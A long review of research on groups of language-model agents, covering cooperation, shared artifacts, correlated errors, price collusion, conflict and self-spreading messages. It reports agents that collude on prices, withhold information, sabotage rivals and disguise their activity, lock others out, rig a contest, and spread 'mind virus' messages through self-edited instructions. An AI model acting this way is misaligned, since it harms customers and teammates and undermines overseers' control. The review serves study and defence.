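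Twelve agents played a donor game, starting with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a program paired them at random as donor and recipient, and the recipient gained twice what the donor gave up. The agents swapped roles each round and never met the same partner twice, so a donor could gain from generosity only if other agents rewarded its reputation. Each donor therefore saw what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what share the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and the same information for one step further back.

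Before playing, each agent wrote down a strategy in one sentence. The half of the agents that finished with the most units went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies by modifying the survivors'. This process continued for ten generations, with the models' weights fixed.

Gifts compound in this game. If nobody gives anything, every agent ends with 10 units. The average is about 394 if every donor gives half of what it has, about 931 if every donor gives 60 per cent, and 30,720 if donors always give everything. Average final units, the study's main measure, can therefore make small differences in generosity look very large.

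With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation sometimes rose but later collapsed, and GPT-4o's average fell slightly in every run. When donors could also give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, Claude's groups did better. Gemini's groups used this punishment in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up with fewer units.

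Selection may not have caused the increase in donations in Claude's groups. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the corresponding GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If Claude makes any strategy it rewrites slightly more generous, donations would rise over the generations even if the program chose survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out this mutation bias, which would be a shared starting bias that acts gradually.

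The remedy is a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from agent to agent without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one for this reason. It also withholds the market's rules from the agents, so they cannot reason their way to a better strategy and selection has to work on existing differences. This makes the test of selection cleaner, but the study does not replicate the donor game, where reasoning about the rules was a large part of what the agents did.

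Information can change as agents pass it on, even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes cite an experiment in which models retold stories to one another. The stories changed in bursts rather than steadily, and they became more alike when each model was connected to more of the others.

### Artifacts that outlive their makers

In the donor game, the experimenters' program carried advice from one generation to the next. Agents can also do this themselves, as they did on the German wikis. Coordination through traces in a shared environment is called stigmergy, a term first used to describe how termites build nests.

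Stigmergy can work with very little support. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that kept no context between turns and had only messages and a shared store in which text gradually decayed. The agents developed ways of managing the store and used it to sustain long, changing pieces of writing. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents coordinated through a common store without being told it was shared or being asked to collaborate. An independent replication gave the same result.

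*TerraLingua* (2026) tests whether such traces accumulate over many generations. Each run places 20 agents, built on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent starts with 50 units of energy and needs food to survive. Even a well-fed agent lasts no more than 100 steps, but it can spend energy to create a successor. It can also leave artifacts, which are named texts of up to 500 tokens that other agents can read, change, move or destroy. A run lasts 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes, unless the population dies out first.

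In one run, early artifacts recorded first meetings and offers to work together. Other agents turned these into a list of projects, then into rules for sharing energy and a detailed plan. Later versions added information from separate notes about where to find food.

The most important control let agents create artifacts that nobody could see afterwards. The table compares this control with the main version, averaging five runs of each.

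| Measure | Visible artifacts | Invisible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run (steps) | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artifacts per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |
| Highly novel artifacts (%) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Complexity score | 0.68 | 0.60 |

A Claude model rated each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything already made in that run, and the novelty score was the average of five ratings. The complexity score came from four measurements of the text, including its vocabulary and how hard it was to compress. A second Claude model judged which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one, which made ancestry traceable. If note C builds on note B, and B builds on note A, C has a lineage depth of 2.

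The deepest lineage in a run averaged a depth of 175 when agents could see artifacts, but lineages stayed shallow when artifacts were invisible. This difference is evidence of transmission, but the control almost guarantees it, because agents cannot build on text they cannot see. Lineage depth is also weak evidence of progress. Most artifacts had a novelty score of zero, so many of the links may have been small edits.

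Lineage depth is even harder to interpret because runs differ in length. When food was plentiful and agents saw 20 steps of history instead of one, the deepest lineage averaged 102 links. *TerraLingua* treats this as relatively shallow, but those populations lasted only 419 steps on average. Their deepest lineages grew by about 0.24 links per step, compared with 0.10 in the main version.

Artifacts would be better evidence of accumulation if they helped later agents do something more successfully. However, populations that could not see artifacts survived about a third longer, which *TerraLingua* suggests was because they had less information to process. Populations that could see artifacts showed more altruism, joint action and specialisation, and less aggression, according to the Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour. The texts also became more complex. Agents were therefore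 passing on and elaborating material, but it is doubtful that they were accumulating useful knowledge. A more direct test would place new agents in a late stage of a run, delete the artifacts for half of them, and compare how well the two halves found food.

### Groups and separate agents with equal resources

Even if a group of agents accumulates useful knowledge, that does not show the group is worth the resources it uses, because the same agents might have done as well alone. A fair test compares the group with the best result from separate agents that use the same total resources. If one agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of ten separate agents will solve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A ten-agent group that succeeds half the time would therefore do much better than a single agent but worse than ten agents that never communicate.

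*SwarmWorld*, an August 2026 paper, compares isolated searches with societies of agents that develop technologies. According to a summary on the website Envisioning, most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing artifact, not when agents communicated. Societies that shared their artifacts developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies than isolated searches did, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artifact. Whether a group is better may therefore depend on whether its owner needs many good results or one excellent one.

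In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar comparison on practical work. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic's usual method instead assigns independent agents to particular sections of code. The table gives the results for the model Mythos Preview.

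| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The raw totals exaggerate the coordinating agents' advantage, because they used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents. They still found three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but roughly half of their findings were outside the core code, the only part the independent agents were told to search. The group's rate falls to about 5 vulnerabilities per million tokens when only the core code is counted, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that measure. That rate may slightly understate the group's efficiency, since it used some of its 27 million tokens to search other code.

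The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. Using both would have been better than using either alone. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, which may have helped them. However, unlike the independent agents, they could both communicate and choose where to search. A third group of 45 agents that could choose where to search but had no forum would show the effect of communication.

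Finding vulnerabilities suits a group because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. In a second experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, a task in which the parts have to fit together. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups had only instructions to form teams, some had a list of teams, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work, much like an orchestrated team. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were poor. They were hard to understand and ran at a speed unsuitable for people.

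Anthropic measured how well the agents worked together by the share of pull requests they merged into the main code, and by how much they worked on the same files. The second measure is the average share of an agent's files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 80 per cent of one file and 20 per cent of another would score 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and an agent that shared no files would score 0.

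The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, groups built on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. One likely reason is that the number of agent pairs whose changes could conflict grows much faster than the group, from 45 pairs with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

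Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its pull requests and did a good deal of work on shared files. By these measures it coordinated best, though it did not build a good game. Anthropic did not have a single agent, or a set of separate agents, attempt the same game with the same resources, so the experiment does not show whether 80 agents achieved more than one could have.

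## Conformity, collusion and conflict

Anthropic's experiments showed other signs of conformity besides the branch name that 18 of 30 game-building agents chose. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

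Copies of a model behave differently only because of random token sampling and the contents of their contexts. If a model gives one branch name a probability of 0.6, an average of 18 out of 30 copies will choose it without communicating.

Researchers call this similarity algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes.

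### One hundred agents with the same error rate

A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a context or an environment. Suppose each of 100 agents has a probability of 0.05 of misreading a new kind of invoice. The expected number of errors is five, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance that all 100 agents fail is 0.05¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If they are fully correlated, all 100 agents fail 5 per cent of the time and none fail otherwise.

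*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple model of agents whose errors are partly correlated. With probability ρ, all the agents share one outcome, and otherwise they err independently.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 5% |

If every error takes the same effort to repair, the average repair effort is also the same in every row. Correlation matters when errors compound or when repair capacity is limited. Suppose a company's staff can redo the work of 20 agents in a day. If errors were independent, they would almost never exceed that capacity, but with full correlation the staff would have 100 errors to repair one time in twenty.

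Correlated errors also make voting less reliable. If 11 agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about six times in a million. With a correlation of 0.3, it is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* concludes that 11 such agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but at that correlation its formula gives an error rate of almost 5 per cent, hardly better than a single agent's.

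Real copies fall between the extremes. In 8,000 runs of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that every model sometimes took different actions on identical inputs. Even the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions.

### Different contexts and different models

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared habits from deliberate coordination. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would be rewarded for matching another player, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

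| Players | No reward for either (%) | Reward for matching (%) | Reward for differing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

The first column measures shared habit, and the change from it measures the response to the reward. Models responded in the right direction, but copies of the same model still made the same choice in more than a quarter of the games in which they should have chosen differently. Using different models cut that rate by two-thirds.

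Different contexts helped less. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models personal details from 50 of the human participants, the models' answers became somewhat more like people's. Copies of the same model were still much worse than people at giving different answers from each other, and the personal details didn't help further when the two players were different models. However, a short personal description is a weak test, because working agents may have weeks of different records in their contexts. Anthropic expects such differences to make agents in ordinary use more varied than those in its experiments.

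Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, with copies agreeing only 12 per cent of the time. The models could therefore produce enough alternatives, but they did not vary their choices enough without this procedure.

Different models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one from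 a competitor may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

Some agreement between models arises because questions differ in difficulty, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of the easy questions and 10 per cent of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each is right half the time overall, so if their answers were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 50 per cent of questions. Instead they are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent, even if they have no flaw in common beyond finding the same questions hard. Researchers should account for difficulty when they explain the agreement, but the shared errors still matter to someone who relies on one model to catch the other's mistakes. Both are wrong on 41 per cent of the questions, rather than the 25 per cent that their overall accuracy suggests.

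When firms use language models that make similar choices, some job applicants may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3 per cent expected if the firms ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

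### Crowding a shared resource

Similarity between agents is most harmful when they need to make different choices. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

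Identical reasoning may have caused the flooding, but self-interest could have caused it too. An agent that sends only a few requests may get nothing once others are sending thousands. Flooding is not inevitable, since *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate in a game about sharing network capacity.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used a smaller game that allows a comparison with chance. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back when there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point. If three agents see that nobody asked last time and all expect the resource to be free, they all ask and overload it. If all three then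 expect another overload, they all hold back and it goes unused.

Suppose three agents share a resource that can serve only one of them. If each asks independently with probability 1/3, two or more ask at once and overload it 25.9 per cent of the time. Mori and Johnson use this kind of random choice as their baseline. Across all their settings, smaller models overloaded the resource 53.8 per cent of the time and larger ones 72.5 per cent, though the two groups also differed in ways the experiment did not control.

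The baseline is demanding, because agents that care only about their own score have no reason to follow it. If each of the other agents requests the resource with probability *p*, a request succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)² and holding back succeeds with probability *p*². These are equal when *p* is 1/2, so independent, self-interested agents would overload the resource half the time. The smaller models overloaded it about that often, and the larger models did so more often, which suggests that the larger models' choices were correlated.

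*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that model diversity increases overload when a resource is scarce and reduces it when the resource is plentiful. The experiments are weak evidence against mixing models as a remedy. They used seven agents built on very small models, with 124 to 410 million weights, and the "identical" agents that did best under scarcity were a calculated baseline of independent coin flips rather than copies of a language model. Among the populations that learned from rewards, the identical one did worst under scarcity.

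Sharing information does not always help. According to *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), accurate shared reports that a service had recovered led agents to use it, but their choices could then become so concentrated that capacity elsewhere went unused. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on who goes where as a possible solution, but the forum would have to do more than pass on facts.

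### Three explanations for matching prices

When competing sellers charge the same high price, customers are worse off whatever the cause. But the cause matters for prevention and for the law, under which high prices generally count as collusion only if the sellers had an agreement.

| Explanation | How it works | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | Sellers exchange messages and agree on a price | The messages contain the agreement, and prices fall when researchers block the channel |
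| Tacit collusion | Without an agreement, each seller keeps its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a cut | Rivals punish a cut and later return to the high price, and prices fall when sellers stop caring about future profit |
| Identical reasoning | Each seller arrives at the same price separately | Sellers choose that price before seeing any rival's, and do not respond when a rival cuts |

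Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each bought at a wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private message channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An undated forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports the same behaviour from every model tested, in auctions with three buyers and three sellers.

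When Anthropic's sellers had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not establish it, because sellers of identical goods also match under perfect competition, at prices close to 10. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were or how sellers responded when one cut its price, so the result fits more than one row of the table.

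Two independent studies offer better evidence. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used sellers that were built on DeepSeek-R1 and could not communicate with each other. The table shows how far the sellers' prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two with a long time horizon | 22 |
| Two with a short time horizon | about 0 |
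| One of each | 10 |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7 |
| Two with models of different sizes | 21 |
| Three with a long time horizon | 36 |
| Four | 11 |
| Five | 3 |

The two short-horizon sellers priced competitively even though they shared a model. For prices to rise, the sellers also had to care about future profit, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly affected it.

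### Markets with sellers from different companies

In the other study, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market with models from up to four companies. Each seller had a cost of 1, saw the last 20 rounds of prices and had no way to send messages. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. Lee scored each market by its average profit per seller:

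collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit was about 0.08 and monopoly profit about 0.20, so a market with an average profit of 0.14 would score about 0.5. Each of 11 mixtures of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows results for eight of these mixtures over the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
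|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers scored below zero because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they competed. A measure based on profit alone can therefore make a market with high prices look competitive.

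Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to keep prices high because it started highest, but the DeepSeek sellers that slightly undercut it earned more, so a regulator that looked for the most profitable seller would miss the one that had kept prices up.

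The sellers seemed to match prices partly because they reasoned identically. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, an outcome that rational colluders would avoid.

The other runs are harder to classify. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers followed about half of new price cuts with a cut of their own in the next round, so they were adjusting to rivals. Later, Gemini sellers did so only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent, which is weak punishment. The sellers often wrote about cooperation and stability in their plans, but as Lee notes, a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choices.

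Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. Four Claude sellers in Lee's market charged over 40 per cent more than the competitive price, while four DeepSeek-R1 sellers in Keppo and colleagues' market charged only 11 per cent more. Adding competitors therefore does not reliably keep prices competitive across models and markets.

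### False reports and unshared facts

Agents in a group depend on one another for information as well as for restraint. Anthropic tested whether a model could detect an unreliable source. The model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

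Newer models did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. The scouts followed a script, so the test does not show how models would cope with a liar that changed its story after a contradiction.

Too little trust can be as harmful as too much. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. Every agent sees three reasons for Ann and one for Ben, but together they have four reasons for Ben. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose Ann. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

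Anthropic gave groups of four agents such choices about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent in groups built on the other models. If each agent had flipped a coin, a majority would have been right 31 per cent of the time, so the other models' groups did little better than chance, or worse. Telling agents to be more sceptical might protect them from a lying scout, but it could also make them dismiss the one colleague who has a decisive fact.

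Agents may also fail to share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), groups of ten agents worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79 per cent as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow. The figure was 50 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and only 17 per cent for o3, a stronger model from the same company.

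To find the reason, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15 per cent. They conclude that o3 withheld information. It is less clear whether o3-mini did the same. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in ordinary play, but its performance fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the number of requests may have contributed to the drop.

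Giving agents a small bonus for sharing helped models that had withheld information, and explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit helped models that had struggled with the task. A company that runs all the agents could make both of these simple changes, but separate owners would first have to agree on who would fund the bonus.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Conflict can arise even when nobody intends harm. Anthropic based a test on a problem it had seen in real use. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages on a shared machine. None of the agents initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

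All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, lock one another out and disguise their own activity. Their work kept being undone because their instructions conflicted, although an agent in that position has some reason to suspect an opponent.

Anthropic classified the endings by what stopped the conflict. A run ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way, by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up.

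| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |

Agents sometimes behaved badly before reaching a truce. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. In many successful runs, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide.

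Some Mythos 5 agents with conflicting instructions held a contest to see which of three languages gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up their instructions, which ended the conflict, but an owner might object that the agents had made a decision that belonged to people.

Conflict was more likely in this setting than it would be in a well-run company, because every agent had enough access to shut out the others. Narrower permissions could prevent much of the damage, even if the agents never reached an agreement.

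### Do more capable models coordinate better?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's tests. Newer models were better at detecting the lying scout, Mythos 5 was far ahead on hidden profiles, and it almost always reached a truce. But capability and age are hard to separate, because a newer model may also have had better training for working with others. Every group contained copies of one Claude model, and Anthropic built the models, designed the scenarios and scored the results.

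Even those results are mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models were not consistently better at avoiding conflict, because they could be quick to lock others out before looking for a settlement. In its game-building experiment, Sonnet 5 coordinated better than Mythos Preview.

Studies of other developers' models give the claim less support. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between general capability and group performance (a correlation of 0.16), though with only eight models they could easily have missed a moderate one. In Mori and Johnson's study, larger models overloaded the resource more often. With every model tested in *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents that divided two tasks between them succeeded less often than one agent that did both.

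These results may be compatible, because the tasks require different abilities. Finding a contradiction between two reports is a reasoning problem, so a better reasoner should do well. Sharing a scarce resource requires agents to make different choices, and reasoning that leads them all to the same answer makes this harder. But in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models trained to reason step by step were better than others at choosing different answers when that earned a reward. These independent studies mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the improvement in Anthropic's newest models extends to other companies' models or to groups that mix models from different companies.

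## How behaviour spreads between agents, and whether safety carries over

In the earlier invoice example, one agent copied a date rule from another agent's code, and a third agent learned the rule from that copy without ever opening the original code. A goal, an error or an instruction can spread between agents in the same way.

Suppose a coding agent wrongly concludes that a project's tests are broken and that everyone should skip them. The table shows three ways this mistake could spread to other agents.

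| Route | What happens | Who may read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The agent tells a colleague to skip the tests | The colleague | Until the colleague's context ends |
| Shared environment | The agent adds the advice to the project's help page | Every agent that opens the page | Until someone corrects the page |
| Stored memory | The colleague saves the advice in its own notes | The colleague, in later sessions | Until someone deletes the note |

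The routes often combine. The colleague may get the advice in a message, save it, and add it to the help page a week later. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats sending a message and saving information as separate steps because saved information can influence agents again long after the conversation has ended.

A shared environment can also affect many agents at once without any agent influencing another. Anderson distinguishes this from spread between agents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. If a thousand agents read the same misleading page, their failures may be correlated, and the remedy is to correct the page, since there is no chain of agents to interrupt.

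Shared records can also help agents that are already doing something wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, passed knowledge to one another through a shared record.

### When a note keeps spreading

Suppose each agent that adopts a note posts it where four others read it, and 30 per cent of readers adopt it. Each adopter then leads to an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new adopters, so the note spreads. If only 15 per cent of readers adopt it, each adopter leads to an average of 0.6 new adopters, and the note eventually stops spreading. To sustain its spread, each adopter must lead to more than one new adopter on average, which with four readers requires an adoption rate above 25 per cent.

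The table shows the average number of new adopters in each round, starting from a single agent.

| Round | 30% adopt | 15% adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 38.3 | almost 0 |

At 15 per cent, the first agent leads to an average of only 1.5 further adopters in total. Even at 30 per cent, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) that none of the first four readers adopts the note. When later rounds are included, a note that starts with one agent dies out about 60 per cent of the time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a note cannot spread.

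This calculation assumes that there are always new readers. In a small team, the same agents read most of the notes, and once half of them have adopted a note, four readings of it produce 0.6 new adopters instead of 1.2. The calculation also assumes that every reader is equally likely to adopt the note. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of agents run on a model that always adopts it, and the rest on models that never do. A company that used only the susceptible model would then get four new adopters for each existing one.

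The calculation also leaves out agents that drop the note, persuade others to drop it, or give in only after reading it several times, as well as changes to the note as agents reword it. It doesn't show how fast the note spreads, because a round could take a minute or a month.

### Messages built to spread

Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of spread, in which agents persuade one another through ordinary messages. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on.

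These ideas came from having a language model revise candidate messages over many rounds and keeping the ones that spread best. The results therefore show what can spread when someone tries to make it spread, but not how often this happens by itself.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns. The researchers gave one of them a belief and an urge to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. Two of the beliefs tested were mostly benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people). An agent counted as a convert only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the belief.

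The benign beliefs spread in almost every model tested. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some converted agents abandoned their coding work and discussed "purging" colleagues that had not joined, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Few agents adopted any belief when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

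The second experiment tested whether a message could survive many such steps. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the harness wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. Agents that had accepted the message then met new agents. Each message asked for one of four actions, from saving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. The table shows what happened at each meeting, by where the carrier had stored the message. The carrier's standing instructions were a file that it could edit and that the harness loaded at the start of every session.

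| Where the carrier kept the message | New agent adopted it (%) | Carrier failed to pass it on (%) | New agent did not accept it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, written by the researchers | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Standing instructions, written by the agent | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Another file | 17 | 68 | 14 |

At a success rate of 55 per cent, a message keeps spreading if each carrier meets about two new agents on average (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8). At 17 per cent, each carrier must meet about six. Most of the difference between the two rates came from carriers that overlooked or dismissed what was in their files. An agent is therefore much easier to turn into a lasting carrier if it can rewrite its own standing instructions, and a developer can remove its ability to do so.

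Messages that contained beliefs often changed in content as agents passed them on. In one chain, a message about AI rights became a general appeal to treat other agents as real. In another, a claim about dependence on American technology became a note about the Linux system the agents ran on. The share of agents that passed something on did not fall as the content changed, so counting those agents would not have been enough to detect the change. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less.

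Many of the successful messages used similar language about memory, continuity, resonance and secret protocols. Most of this similarity came from the model that wrote them, rather than from selection for messages that spread well. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same model write new messages without any selection, 96 per cent dealt with consciousness or persistence, compared with 99 per cent of the selected ones. Removing these themes did tend to make messages less effective, especially harmful ones, but some messages without them also spread well.

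### What stopped the spread

Susceptibility depended heavily on the agent's model. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the message in its own instructions. It deleted the message and warned its partner. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to these requests for actions as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So resistance to one kind of message is a poor guide to resistance to another, and general capability did not predict resistance well either.

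Agents with no task and no role were the easiest to persuade. Giving agents a task limited the spread mainly because those carrying the message focused on their work and did not pass it on. Agents were more suspicious when the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions that warned about ideas designed to spread themselves. It stopped the spread of all four actions. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to remove the message from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond the first new agent. They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5.

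Without such a warning, an agent may recognise manipulation and go along with it anyway. In one published exchange, a carrier remarked on the pressure tactics in its message but still sent the whole text. The new agent had said it would refuse anything manipulative, yet it praised the message for being honest about those tactics and adopted it. A single exchange cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to test whether agents resist manipulation as well as whether they recognise it.

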